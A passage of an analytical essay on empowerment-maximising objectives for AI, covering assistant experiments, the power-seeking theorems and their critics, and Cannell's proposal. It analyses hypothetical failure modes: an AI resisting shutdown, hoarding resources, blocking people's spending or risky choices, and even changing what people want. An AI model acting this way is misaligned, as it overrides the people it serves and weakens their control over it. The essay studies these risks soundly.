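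The obvious remedy is for the assistant to consider everyone's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. An assistant with Heitzig and Potham's objective, which favours whoever has the least power, would not ignore a bystander trapped in a corner. The objective would still need weights to set how much the user should give up to free the bystander, and the experiment does not show how to choose them.

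### Programmers at work

In 2024, Myers and colleagues made larger tests practical by learning an estimate of effective empowerment instead of sampling random trajectories, but the people in their experiments were simulated. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) note in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that earlier work had mostly used gridworlds and simple video games. They turned to programming, where many people already use an assistant that suggests how to continue their code.

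One coding assistant learns to complete a programmer's text only as far as a language model can predict it, and to stop where the programmer has something to decide. This relates to empowerment because the information a keystroke carries about the future cannot exceed the uncertainty about that keystroke. When the next keystrokes are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant might as well do it.

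Ellis and colleagues first tested their assistant on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. One such model solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with their assistant and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative. In another pairing, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline, but only the most favourable pairings in the detailed results come close to that.

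Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (pieces of words) per suggestion. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Participants may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues do not report that participants solved more problems with it.

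This is the most realistic of the experiments and the furthest from a superhuman optimiser. The assistant imitates the predictable parts of existing programs rather than searching for futures in which the programmer can do more, and the programmer can reject every suggestion with a keystroke. It therefore cannot look for a plan that scores well for a bad reason. As with the lander, the experimenters added information about what people like through the settings. The simulations used a predictability threshold of 0.32, but the human study used 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

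The 2026 papers by Heitzig and Potham and by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use toy situations and random one-step cases. These help compare measures, but they provide little evidence about how an assistant would treat a real person over months.

### What longer planning would change

Planning further ahead should fix failures where the benefit of helping lies just beyond the assistant's horizon. These include the closed door and the two-way corridor, provided that the empowerment measure itself uses the longer horizon and counts only the user's options. Longer planning may also prevent some of the harm to bystanders. An assistant with a horizon of three steps gains nothing by clearing a corner five steps from the user. With a longer horizon, the corner becomes one more place the user could go, and clearing it also lets the bystander out.

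Looking further ahead should make matters worse where people want something that ends or narrows their options. The one-way alcove is the clearest case, and landing a craft that will never fly again is another. Competition over a bottleneck could also get worse if the objective counts only one person, because an assistant with a longer horizon would recognise the bottleneck's value sooner and have more reason to occupy it. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since they gave their assistants more abilities but kept the horizon at three steps.

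The experiments offer almost no evidence on some questions. None of the simulated helpers could alter a person's abilities or wishes. The leader's decision rule was fixed, and the user and the bystander always took the shortest path. Real people could have changed, but they took part for only about an hour. None of the tests gave a helper the chance to gain money, copy itself or resist being switched off, so the fact that no helper did these things is not evidence that one wouldn't.

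The experiments also differ from a superhuman AI's situation in the quality of the world model. Yang and colleagues gave each assistant 1.25 million practice steps on a grid of 25 squares, which is enough to try nearly everything. An AI that plans decades ahead for a whole society cannot practise like this. It would have to rely on predictions about situations that have never occurred, and some of its plans might get the highest scores because of mistakes in those predictions.

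## What the power-seeking theorems prove about this objective

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Critics and supporters of a human-empowerment AI can both cite this result, though the theorems alone don't prove either case. Critics can argue that such an AI would seek power for itself, as most agents would, while supporters can argue that because power helps with nearly every goal, an AI that gives people power serves them whatever they want.

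### One end state or three

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between by acting. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. One leads to a single end state, A, where the agent will stay forever. The other lets it choose between three equally permanent end states, B, C and D. Nobody knows the reward function, so let the reward of each end state be an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected reward of A is 1/2. The expected reward of the best of B, C and D is 3/4, because the highest of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the larger branch contains the best one with probability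 3/4.

POWER generalises the 1/2 and the 3/4 to any state $s$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula averages this over the possible reward functions. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. From the junction, the agent can collect the highest reward among B, C and D at every later step, for a discounted total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that reward. The fraction cancels this factor, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4 for any $\gamma$, and A has a POWER of 1/2.

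Empowerment ranks these two states in the same order as POWER, at 1.58 bits for the junction and 0 for A, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose a traveller passes through one of two towns and then settles in one of two cities. On one map her choice of town fixes the city, and on another she can choose the city separately. Both maps give her two reachable places at each stage, so her empowerment is 1 bit whether it is measured one stage ahead or two. Turner and colleagues use a similar case to argue for POWER, which is higher on the second map because she can choose both the better town and the better city. If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 and both stages count equally, her best total averages 1.33 on the second map and 1.23 on the first.

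### How "most" is counted

Uniform rewards are only one assumption, and a reward function that rewards only A favours the smaller branch. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1. The 10 goes to the larger branch in 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to A, B, C and D. A claim that "most reward functions" favour the larger branch means that, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

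The guarantee requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one. If A and B trade places on the map, everything the agent could do in the smaller branch becomes something it can do in the larger. Each policy determines how much discounted time the agent spends in each state, and every such list of times from the smaller branch must appear, after the swap, among those from the larger. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller branch with one that favours the larger. When A has the highest reward, exchanging the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward in the larger branch. Here A can also be swapped with C or D, which raises the minimum ratio of reward functions favouring the larger branch to those favouring the smaller from 1:1 to 3:1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more swaps always mean a stronger tendency to favour the larger branch.

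The version that holds for every discount factor requires an exact copy, and Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. Another version considers only the average reward per step over an endless future. It compares the states or cycles in which the agent can end up, so the routes to them can differ. This version covers shutdown because being switched off is usually one permanent state, whereas a running agent can end up in many. In Pac-Man, a player who is caught stays in a single "game over" state, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding capture is therefore optimal in the long run for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

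These results cover exactly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that an optimal agent with a discount factor near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Agents that are not optimal

Later papers relaxed the optimality requirement. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to a class of suboptimal policies, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended them to agents that learn their own goals.

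According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli's result covers decision-makers that are "parametrically retargetable", meaning that changing a parameter can redirect them across a family of goals. They don't have to be optimal. If a careless travel agent books the destination her customers name nine times out of ten, swapping A and B in their requests also swaps A and B in her bookings, so the pairing argument works despite her mistakes. It fails for a travel agent who sends everyone to A regardless of what they ask for.

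Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on assumptions about which goals are compatible with an agent's training. This matters if a developer tries to train an AI to maximise human power and it learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Nobody would then know the AI's goal, so an argument about the many goals it might have would be more relevant than one about the intended formula.

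Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a general caution against using the behaviour of optimal policies to infer how trained ones behave. The caution applies less to a superhuman optimiser, which by definition finds near-maximal plans. It is relevant to whether training would produce such an optimiser, and what goal that optimiser would have.

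### Counting states and counting reasons

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems support a much weaker claim than the one people use them to defend. An agent that avoids being switched off need not want to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define POWER as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek that to save whales. Thorstad adds that an agent can want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

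The bank example is less reassuring for a human-empowerment AI. Such an AI has only one value, so no separate concern for fairness could hold it back. But the people it might rob are among those whose power it is supposed to maximise, so their losses would lower its score. How much this protects them depends on how the objective combines different people's power.

Thorstad also questions the theorem's counting of states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Engineers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, the reason is presumably that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states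 about equally. In that case, the number of states in a branch is a poor guide to how attractive the branch is.

This objection applies to the defence as well as to the warning. If rewards are independent and uniform, a person with eight rooms to choose from has an expected best value of 8/9, or about 0.89. A person with the panel of ten lamp switches has 1,024 patterns to choose from, and an expected best value above 0.999. Each lamp pattern counts as a separate chance of finding something wonderful, so an AI that maximised people's POWER on this assumption would build them a Dreamland.

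Thorstad's last objection is that the number of ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to have any of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a mugger, but he didn't avoid being one by luck, because he learned his values rather than getting them from a shuffle. Listing more crimes he could commit would add many criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

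Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher whose work Thorstad discusses, accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. He doubts that disempowering humans would preserve them, since it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. He also argues that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up makes its usefulness a tautology.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He drops the assumption that rewards add up over time and lets an agent have any preferences over final outcomes. If everything an agent could bring about in one situation is also possible in another, no such preferences make the first situation better. Tarsney agrees that this is elementary, but it implies that some agents would make a sacrifice or take a risk to get into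 the second situation. He also concedes that real choices rarely fit the condition, because almost every action closes off something that another leaves open. The result is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Most goals would favour taking that chance unless the agent's prospects are already good or the sacrifice is very large.

### An objective that somebody chose

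A human-empowerment objective is a single reward function that anyone can read. Suppose that at the fork from earlier, A means that the AI hands over its tools and switches itself off, which leaves people with 3 bits of power. In B, C and D it keeps running, and people have 2, 1 and 0 bits. The theorem applies, and staying on is optimal under 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the outcomes as rewards. But the actual objective gives A the highest reward, so the AI switches itself off. Six of the 18 assignments give the highest reward to D, where people have no power. These six count towards the theorem's majority, although nobody has proposed the objectives they describe.

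With different numbers the AI would stay on, for instance if people would lose a valuable assistant when it shut down. TheAI's choice depends on how much power people have in each state, which the theorem doesn't specify. The warning therefore needs a separate argument that gaining power is an effective way for the AI to give people power.

Tarsney's condition comes closer to supplying a result about this objective, because it holds for every set of preferences. But an AI that is still running does not have every option that a switched-off AI has. It can usually do nothing, but if people wanted it off and it keeps running, they have lost the use of the switch. Running idle and being off therefore differ in human empowerment, which is what this AI maximises.

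An AI can also gain power without taking it from people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. Similarly, people could have great power alongside a very capable AI that did whatever they asked. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER disempower others.

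### Cannell's limit

The defence uses the same theorems on people's behalf. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify maximising the leader's choices partly by citing theoretical work which, as they put it, shows that choice is a useful subgoal for a large proportion of rational agents. Cannell goes further. In the discussion below *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he claims that the best plan for a person's power becomes the best plan for their values as the discount factor approaches 1:

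$$\lim_{\beta\to1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}V(w_t)\Big).$$

In this formula, $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $P$ is the person's power in it, $V$ is how much they value it, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The function $f$ turns an objective into a plan. Cannell says the claim holds for a wide class of values, and the discount factors it needs seem to overlap with those of real people. He later takes the same limit for an AI that samples possible futures, favouring those that are both likely and high-scoring.

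The claim is plausible for goals that can wait. Suppose someone could use what they have now and get a value of 1 per step forever, or spend 100 steps building up resources and then get 2 per step forever. With a discount factor of $\beta$, waiting is better if $\beta^{100}$ is more than one half. At $\beta=0.99$ it is 0.37, so they should use what they have now. At $\beta=0.999$ it is 0.90, so they should build up resources first, whether they want to paint or cure diseases.

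An apparent counterexample from Turner and colleagues depends on a delay that hardly matters in Cannell's limit. In a small environment they constructed, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, at a discount factor of 1. With independent uniform rewards, the action that leads to more POWER has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is a detour for most reward functions. But after the detour, the agent can still reach everything worth ending up with after the other action, only later.

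A permanent fork, like the earlier one-way door to the alcove, is a more serious problem. A helper that maximises a person's POWER will take them to the junction with B, C and D. If they most want A, they will never reach it, and no discount factor makes the helper's plan as good for them as going to A. The average loss is small. With uniform rewards, the best of all four end states has an expected value of 4/5, and the person gets 3/4. But the whole loss falls on the quarter of people who prefer A, who can expect 3/5 instead of 4/5, and anyone who cares only about A gets nothing they value.

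Cannell has a good argument for accepting such losses. Human values change over time and the errors in any model of them grow, so the AI should plan for a broad range of things that people might come to want, as POWER does. If the AI has to choose a branch before anyone knows the person's goal, and the person will then choose perfectly, the branch with the most POWER has the highest expected value. The argument depends on both conditions. A person who picks at random among B, C and D gets 1/2 on average, no more than at A. A person who already knows that they want A could tell the AI, but an AI that considers only their power would not use the information.

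### Two rules for the same posting

The argument from uncertainty also needs an assumption about how likely different goals are. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be right for every such assumption, even among assumptions that favour no particular outcome in advance. In his example, an employer will post a worker to one of four towns by lottery. Under one rule, the worker can strike out a town, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Under the other rule, she can favour a town, which gives it a chance of 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

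A worker who would be happy anywhere except in one town should prefer to strike it out, since she then avoids it for certain. A worker who would be happy in only one of the four should prefer the other rule. Tarsney calls these agents easy and hard to please. An AI that maximises a person's power has to choose a rule, and its measure determines which one:

| How the rules are judged | Strike out one town | Favour one town |
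|---|---|---|
| Chance of a happy posting, easy to please | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of a happy posting, hard to please | 33% | 50% |
| Expected value, independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Channel capacity (bits) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Goal-attainment power (bits), each town a goal | −1.17 | 0.00 |
| The same, with avoiding each town as four more goals | 2.15 | 1.92 |

The last two rows use a reliability parameter $\zeta$ of 2 and ignore delay. Channel capacity is higher under the rule that suits people who are easy to please. Goal-attainment power is higher under the opposite rule if the only goals counted are reaching each of the four towns, but higher under the first rule if avoiding a town also counts as a goal. The average behind POWER does not distinguish between the rules. An AI that maximises any of these measures acts on an assumption about what people want, even though its designers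 never intended it to. The stakes are small with four towns, but a superhuman optimiser would apply the same assumption to every choice it made for everyone.

### Wanting to die

Cannell concedes that his limit does not hold for somebody who wants to die. Suppose a person values each step of life at 0 and each step after their death at 1. Dying at once is worth $\beta/(1-\beta)$ to them, and living forever is worth 0. Their power is zero once they are dead, so the plan that maximises it keeps them alive as long as possible. The difference in value is 99 at $\beta=0.99$ and 999 at $\beta=0.999$, so it grows as $\beta$ approaches 1 instead of vanishing as it was supposed to.

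This person is an extreme case of somebody who prefers A at the fork. The theorems allow for such people because they apply to most reward functions, not all. A less drastic example would be someone who wants a forest protected so securely that nobody, including themselves, can ever cut it down. They want to permanently give up part of their power, the ability to cut down the forest.

### After the power has been gathered

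Even people whose goals can wait will eventually want to use their power for different things. One person might want to build a cathedral and another an observatory. For the first 100 steps, both should raise money and train builders, so an AI that knows nothing about their goals can help either of them equally well. At step 101 their plans diverge, and the power formula gives no reason to build a cathedral instead of an observatory.

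As $\beta$ approaches 1, the early stage, on which everyone agrees, also matters less. The first 100 steps carry $1-\beta^{100}$ of the total weight, which is 63 per cent at $\beta=0.99$, about 10 per cent at 0.999 and 1 per cent at 0.9999. Cannell needs $\beta$ close to 1 to make gathering power first worthwhile, but almost all the value then depends on what happens afterwards.

Commenters on the essay make this point without the arithmetic. One compares the pursuit of power to an ocean that all rivers reach, where the water no longer shows where it started. Cannell remarks that the values furthest from empowerment are the ones most likely to change anyway. Another commenter replies that these values also determine whether the distant future contains a varied civilisation or only paperclips.

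Cannell answers that an AI maximising people's power increases their ability to achieve their long-term goals, whatever those are. On this view, the people choose between the cathedral and the observatory, so the AI doesn't have to. That is reasonable if the AI lets them choose and then build. But the AI continues to score their power after handing over the money, and a finished cathedral may give them fewer options than the money did.

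He also suggests combining the two approaches, using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The learned values would help with a good dinner tonight. But the cathedral is a long-term goal, so it would be left to the empowerment objective, which gives the AI no reason to get it built.

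## Whether the AI would save resources instead of letting people use them

Even if the AI has no reason to build the cathedral, the people who want it could pay for it with the money the AI has raised, if the AI lets them spend it. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, doubts that it would. He writes that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his acting on his wishes, "because I might spend my power on them". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He separates what people ultimately want, such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power they seek as a means to it. He argues that the AI would help them get the power but would not want them to exchange it for anything else.

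Cannell concedes that long-term planning favours saving over spending, and adds that people face the same conflict whenever they decide whether to spend or invest. But he thinks designers can reduce the problem in several ways.

### Spending half

One of his suggestions is to give the AI the same discount factor as people, so that it will sacrifice some of their future options for present ones. He warns against setting the discount factor too low, because power and values converge only when it is high.

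A small calculation shows what this can achieve. Let a person's power in each period be $\log_2$ of their wealth, so that doubling their wealth adds 1 bit, and let the AI maximise the discounted sum of these bits. If the person spends half their wealth once, on something with no lasting use, they have 1 bit less in every later period. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total loss is

$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

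The loss is 9 bits at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 bit at 0.5. It shrinks as the AI becomes less patient, but it never becomes a gain, because the formula has no term for what the person bought. The loss is smaller if the person can earn the money back. If the gap halves every period, the loss at a discount factor of 0.9 is about 1.6 bits.

A lower discount factor helps when the AI must choose between giving people power now and giving it to them later. With a low enough factor, the AI would hand over an inheritance today instead of locking it up for twenty years, but it would still score highest if the heir left the money in the bank.

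### Options the AI would leave open

The calculation counts wealth as power whether or not the AI lets anyone use it. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that counts only goals the AI would let people attain, so money that nobody may spend adds no power. An AI that maximises this kind of measure therefore has a reason to permit some spending.

Suppose the AI can offer a person a one-time option to spend half their wealth. Having the option adds 1 bit now, and using it removes 9 bits later at a discount factor of 0.9. The AI gains by offering the option only if the probability that the person uses it is below 1/9. The table gives this limit for other discount factors, and for an option to spend only 1 per cent of the person's wealth.

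| Discount factor | Cost of spending half (bits) | Highest acceptable chance of use | Cost of spending 1% (bits) | Highest acceptable chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | 0.13 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 1.4 | 70% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1% | 14.5 | 7% |

So a sufficiently impatient AI would allow even large purchases, although its score would be higher if nobody made them. A patient AI would restrict small purchases too, and Cannell's argument that power serves people's values holds only if the AI is patient.

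The limit applies to the probability that people will use an option, which is highest for the things they want most. The AI would therefore rather keep an option that people seldom take than an equally expensive one that they often take. It might let someone sell their house in an emergency, but not to fund a voyage round the world that they have been planning for years. A better world model would make this problem worse, because the AI could predict more accurately who was about to buy what.

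### Dinner, alone or with friends

Cannell also argues that most apparent spending exchanges one kind of power for another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story to tell. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

An AI that maximises power would let people pay for medicine, tools and education, because these leave them able to do more. But it would judge an evening with friends by the influence it produces. If dinner costs 1 per cent of a person's wealth, it has to add about 0.0145 bits to their power in every later period to make up for the lost wealth. Dinner with a well-connected stranger might do that. Old friends who would help anyway may add nothing, so by this standard an evening with them is little better than the meal alone.

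For purchases that are not exchanges, Cannell falls back on his proposal to use learned human values for the short term. He thinks short-term values are much easier to model than long-term ones. This is plausible, because an AI soon finds out whether somebody liked their dinner, and its errors have less time to grow than in a forecast of what that person will want in fifty years.

Someone must then decide how many bits a good dinner is worth. If the AI's discount factor is 0.99, it will allow a dinner that costs 1 per cent of a person's wealth only if the dinner is worth at least 1.4 bits. If enjoyment is given too few bits, the AI will save everything, much as the copilot in the lunar lander hovered when the weight on empowerment was too high. Cannell suggests that the AI could learn people's discounting too, but someone would still have to set the exchange rate between enjoyment and power.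 Long-term projects such as the cathedral would still count as a loss of power.

Heitzig and Potham mention a different compromise, in which the AI learns which goals a person probably has and gives them more weight in the measure of power itself. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose a fund could pay for any one of several buildings, each of which takes one step to complete, and the AI gives no weight to the goal of keeping the money. If $w_g$ is the weight of goal $g$ and the weights add up to 1, the person's power is

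$$\log_2\sum_g w_g\,C_g^{\,2}.$$

Before construction, every building has a capability of 0.99, because it can certainly be built but is one step away. The sum is therefore 0.98. Once an observatory stands, its capability is 1 and all the others are 0, so the sum equals the observatory's weight. Building it increases the person's measured power only if the AI was already more than 98 per cent sure that the observatory was their goal. The AI might be that sure about an astronomer who has talked constantly about observatories for twenty years, but not about someone who would have been happy with either of two buildings and picked one.

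### Power in 2048

In reply to Byrnes, Cannell offers a way to stop the AI from caring how people use their power. Suppose that, with the AI's help, people can transfer their minds to computers in 2048, and that the AI's only goal is to maximise their power in that year. It will then not care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that an AI with this stable goal would not have the problem he described.

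However, the fixed date makes the AI stricter before 2048. Options that people have in 2035 add nothing to its score, while any lasting loss of wealth lowers it. The AI would therefore block every purchase that would not pay for itself by 2048, however unlikely people were to make it. It would also have no reason to care what was left in 2049, unless the measure of power in 2048 included what people could do later. For example, it could deplete farmland to have more to hand over in 2048.

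Cannell wants to generalise the single date to a continuous schedule, with learned discounting and learned short-term values. This would avoid the thirteen years of austerity, but the AI would always have a later date to save for, so spending would be worthwhile only if the learned values made it so.

Cannell and Byrnes both like the idea that the AI first gathers power for people, who then use it as they please. Cannell suggests that by then people may be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer matter. Byrnes replies that the AI would foresee people using up their power while it was still in charge, and could prevent this, for example by changing what people want.

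### When the AI can make people rich

A superhuman optimiser could create far more wealth, whereas a human trustee mostly guards what already exists, so everyday spending would be less of a problem. Cannell expects people in such a future to have almost any pleasure for free. If dinner costs a millionth of a person's wealth, buying it reduces their empowerment by a total of about 0.0014 bits, even at a discount factor of 0.999. Almost any value placed on having a choice of dinner outweighs that loss. The conflict between saving and spending would remain for projects that use a large share of what people have.

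How much growth helps with larger purchases depends on how the AI adds up power over time. If it sums bits, growth doesn't change how much power a person loses by spending half their coins once. In every later period they have half of what they would otherwise have had, whether that is half of a hundred coins or half of a million, and so 1 bit less power.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra power less weight in periods when people already have a lot of it. In its simplest version, with one person and the three parameters for aversion to inequality and risk set to 1, each period adds a penalty of $2^{-\text{power}}$. If power is again $\log_2$ of wealth, the penalty for a person with $W$ coins is $1/W$. Spending half the coins raises it to $2/W in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted increases add up to $99/W$. But if wealth grows by 10 per cent per period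 whatever the person does, they add up to only $9/W$, the same as with a discount factor of 0.9 and no growth.

A choice that adds 1 bit now reduces the current penalty by $1/(2W)$. Without growth, the AI would therefore offer people the chance to spend half only if the probability that they would use it were below 0.5 per cent. The limit rises to 5.6 per cent with 10 per cent growth, and to 51 per cent if wealth doubles every period. An AI that expected to make people very rich would have less reason to make them save while they are poor.

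Using resources reduces people's future power more if growth depends on what they leave unused. Suppose their resources double every period when nobody touches them, and stay constant when people use half each period. The gap between the two cases then widens by 1 bit per period. Simply adding the bits with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a total loss of 90 bits, ten times the loss from using half once. The more productively the AI can invest, the more future power people give up when they use resources.

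There is no point at which people have enough wealth, because every further doubling adds another bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours poorer periods when the AI has to choose between periods, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep increasing wealth. In the simplest version, doubling a person's wealth in every period raises the long-term score by 1 bit, however rich the person already is. Byrnes suspects that a future with maximal power might look like a universe of computing hardware and machinery, all working to build more of the same. He says he doesn't really know, and that the concept may be too vague to settle the question.

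People's limitations might make the AI stop saving earlier. Under goal-attainment power, options that a person can't handle add little or even do harm, as with the overlong menu. Once people have more wealth than they can use well, spending the surplus doesn't reduce their power. But the AI could organise the options better or hire advisers, which would make more wealth useful again. It could also hold the reserves itself on people's behalf, which would increase its own power.

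### Who gets the money

When one person spends money, someone else usually receives it. An AI that looks after everyone's power would therefore count as a loss only the materials and labour that went into something with no further use. Whether it approved of the payment itself would depend on how it combined different people's power.

Heitzig and Potham use

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality. Take $\xi=1$ and let power again be $\log_2$ of wealth. If someone with 16 coins pays 6 to someone with 4, both have 10, and $P$ rises from 1.68 to 2.32. If the poorer person instead pays 2 coins to the richer one, $P$ falls to 0.85. The AI would thus encourage the rich to hire the poor and discourage the poor from buying concert tickets from the rich, regardless of how good the concert was. It could make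 up for the second payment by giving the poorer person more money.

If the AI has a fixed amount to divide between two people, Heitzig and Potham expect it to prefer equal shares in most cases, though they offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis. Let $f(m)$ be the power that a person gets from resources $m$. Equal shares are best if $2^{-\xi f(m)}$ is convex, which means that each additional coin reduces it by less than the one before. Differentiating twice turns this into the condition

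$$f''(m)\le \xi\ln 2\cdot f'(m)^2.$$

The condition always holds for $\log_2$ of wealth, where $f''$ is negative. It also holds if power is proportional to wealth, which Heitzig and Potham find plausible when people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. If each coin hires one helper who settles one yes-or-no question, 20 coins give 20 bits. Spending half would reduce power by 10 bits in every later period instead of 1, so the AI would have a stronger reason to make rich people save.

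Equal division fails when small sums are useless but a larger sum is very useful. Suppose a machine costs 10 coins and gives its owner 3 bits, while any smaller sum gives 0. If the AI has 10 coins to divide between two people, equal shares would give both of them 0 bits, so for every value of $\xi$ it gives all the coins to one person. The formula treats people anonymously, so it provides no reason to choose one over the other.

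They could take turns with the machine. But Heitzig and Potham combine power across people at each moment before adding it up over time. If the turns are so long that the next one hardly affects a person's present power, the AI is nearly indifferent between taking turns and letting one person keep the machine for good. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime, but say they preferred to combine across people first, mostly for practical reasons. In its simplest form, the alternative would favour taking turns if $\xi$ is above 1.

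A large $\xi$ also protects people who have almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains for $k$ others who started with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. This covers one other person when $\xi=1$ and 1,023 when $\xi=10$, and covering eight billion would require a $\xi$ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. However, the AI might devote enormous resources to somebody whose power it can barely increase.

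Cannell has not settled on a way to combine people's power. He suggests that treating humanity as a single coordinated agent might be enough. An AI that did so would have no direct reason to share anything out, because one person who owned everything could make the same choices as eight billion people acting together.

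## Whether the AI would prolong lives and block irreversible choices

Death ends a person's power permanently, whereas someone who has spent all their money can earn more. When a person dies, their channel capacity and effective empowerment both fall to 0 bits, and their POWER with independent uniform rewards falls to 1/2, the lowest value any state can have.

Goal-attainment power is less clear-cut, because it counts a goal as attained whether or not the person brought it about. According to Heitzig and Potham, someone with no influence over which of several mutually exclusive goals comes true scores at most 0 bits. The score can be higher when goals overlap. If a dead gardener's only two goals were blooming roses and a trimmed hedge, and the neighbours took care of both, the gardener would still have 1 bit. Apart from such cases, a dead person scores about zero on this measure too.

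An AI that maximises any of these measures over a long period therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive and healthy. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* lists health and immortality among the things such an AI would help people attain.

It might also restrict them. Suppose a person has eight rooms to choose from, or 3 bits, and a yearly risk of death $q$ of 1 per cent. If the AI adds up their bits with a yearly discount factor of $\gamma$, the expected total is

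$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.999, this is 273 bits. The AI would lock as many as four of the eight rooms to halve the risk, and as many as six to remove it. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would lock none to halve the risk and only one to remove it.

A superhuman optimiser would have better methods than locking doors, such as curing diseases. But curing diseases would make it more protective against the dangers that remain. At a discount factor of 0.999, a climb with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death reduces the expected future empowerment of the person above by about 0.27 bits. If the AI had already removed every other cause of death, the same climb would reduce it by 3 bits, because the climber would have more future empowerment to lose.

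These results hold only if the AI keeps counting the years after a person dies. In the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula, each period adds a penalty of $2^{-\text{power}}$, which is 1/8 for a person with 3 bits and 1 for a dead person. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties total 12.5 if the person lives forever. If the person dies now, they total 100 when the penalties continue after death, but only 1 when the model stops at death. In that last case, the AI would prefer the person to die at once.

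In a model with many people, one death would not end the calculation, but a programmer might well end it at human extinction. Extinction would then score better than an endless future in which everyone had less than about 6.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem in their example of a robot that people can destroy. The destroyed robot stays in a permanent state, and the people who relied on it go on losing power. The model needs to treat human deaths the same way, as permanent states with continuing losses.

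### Five hundred years, then no

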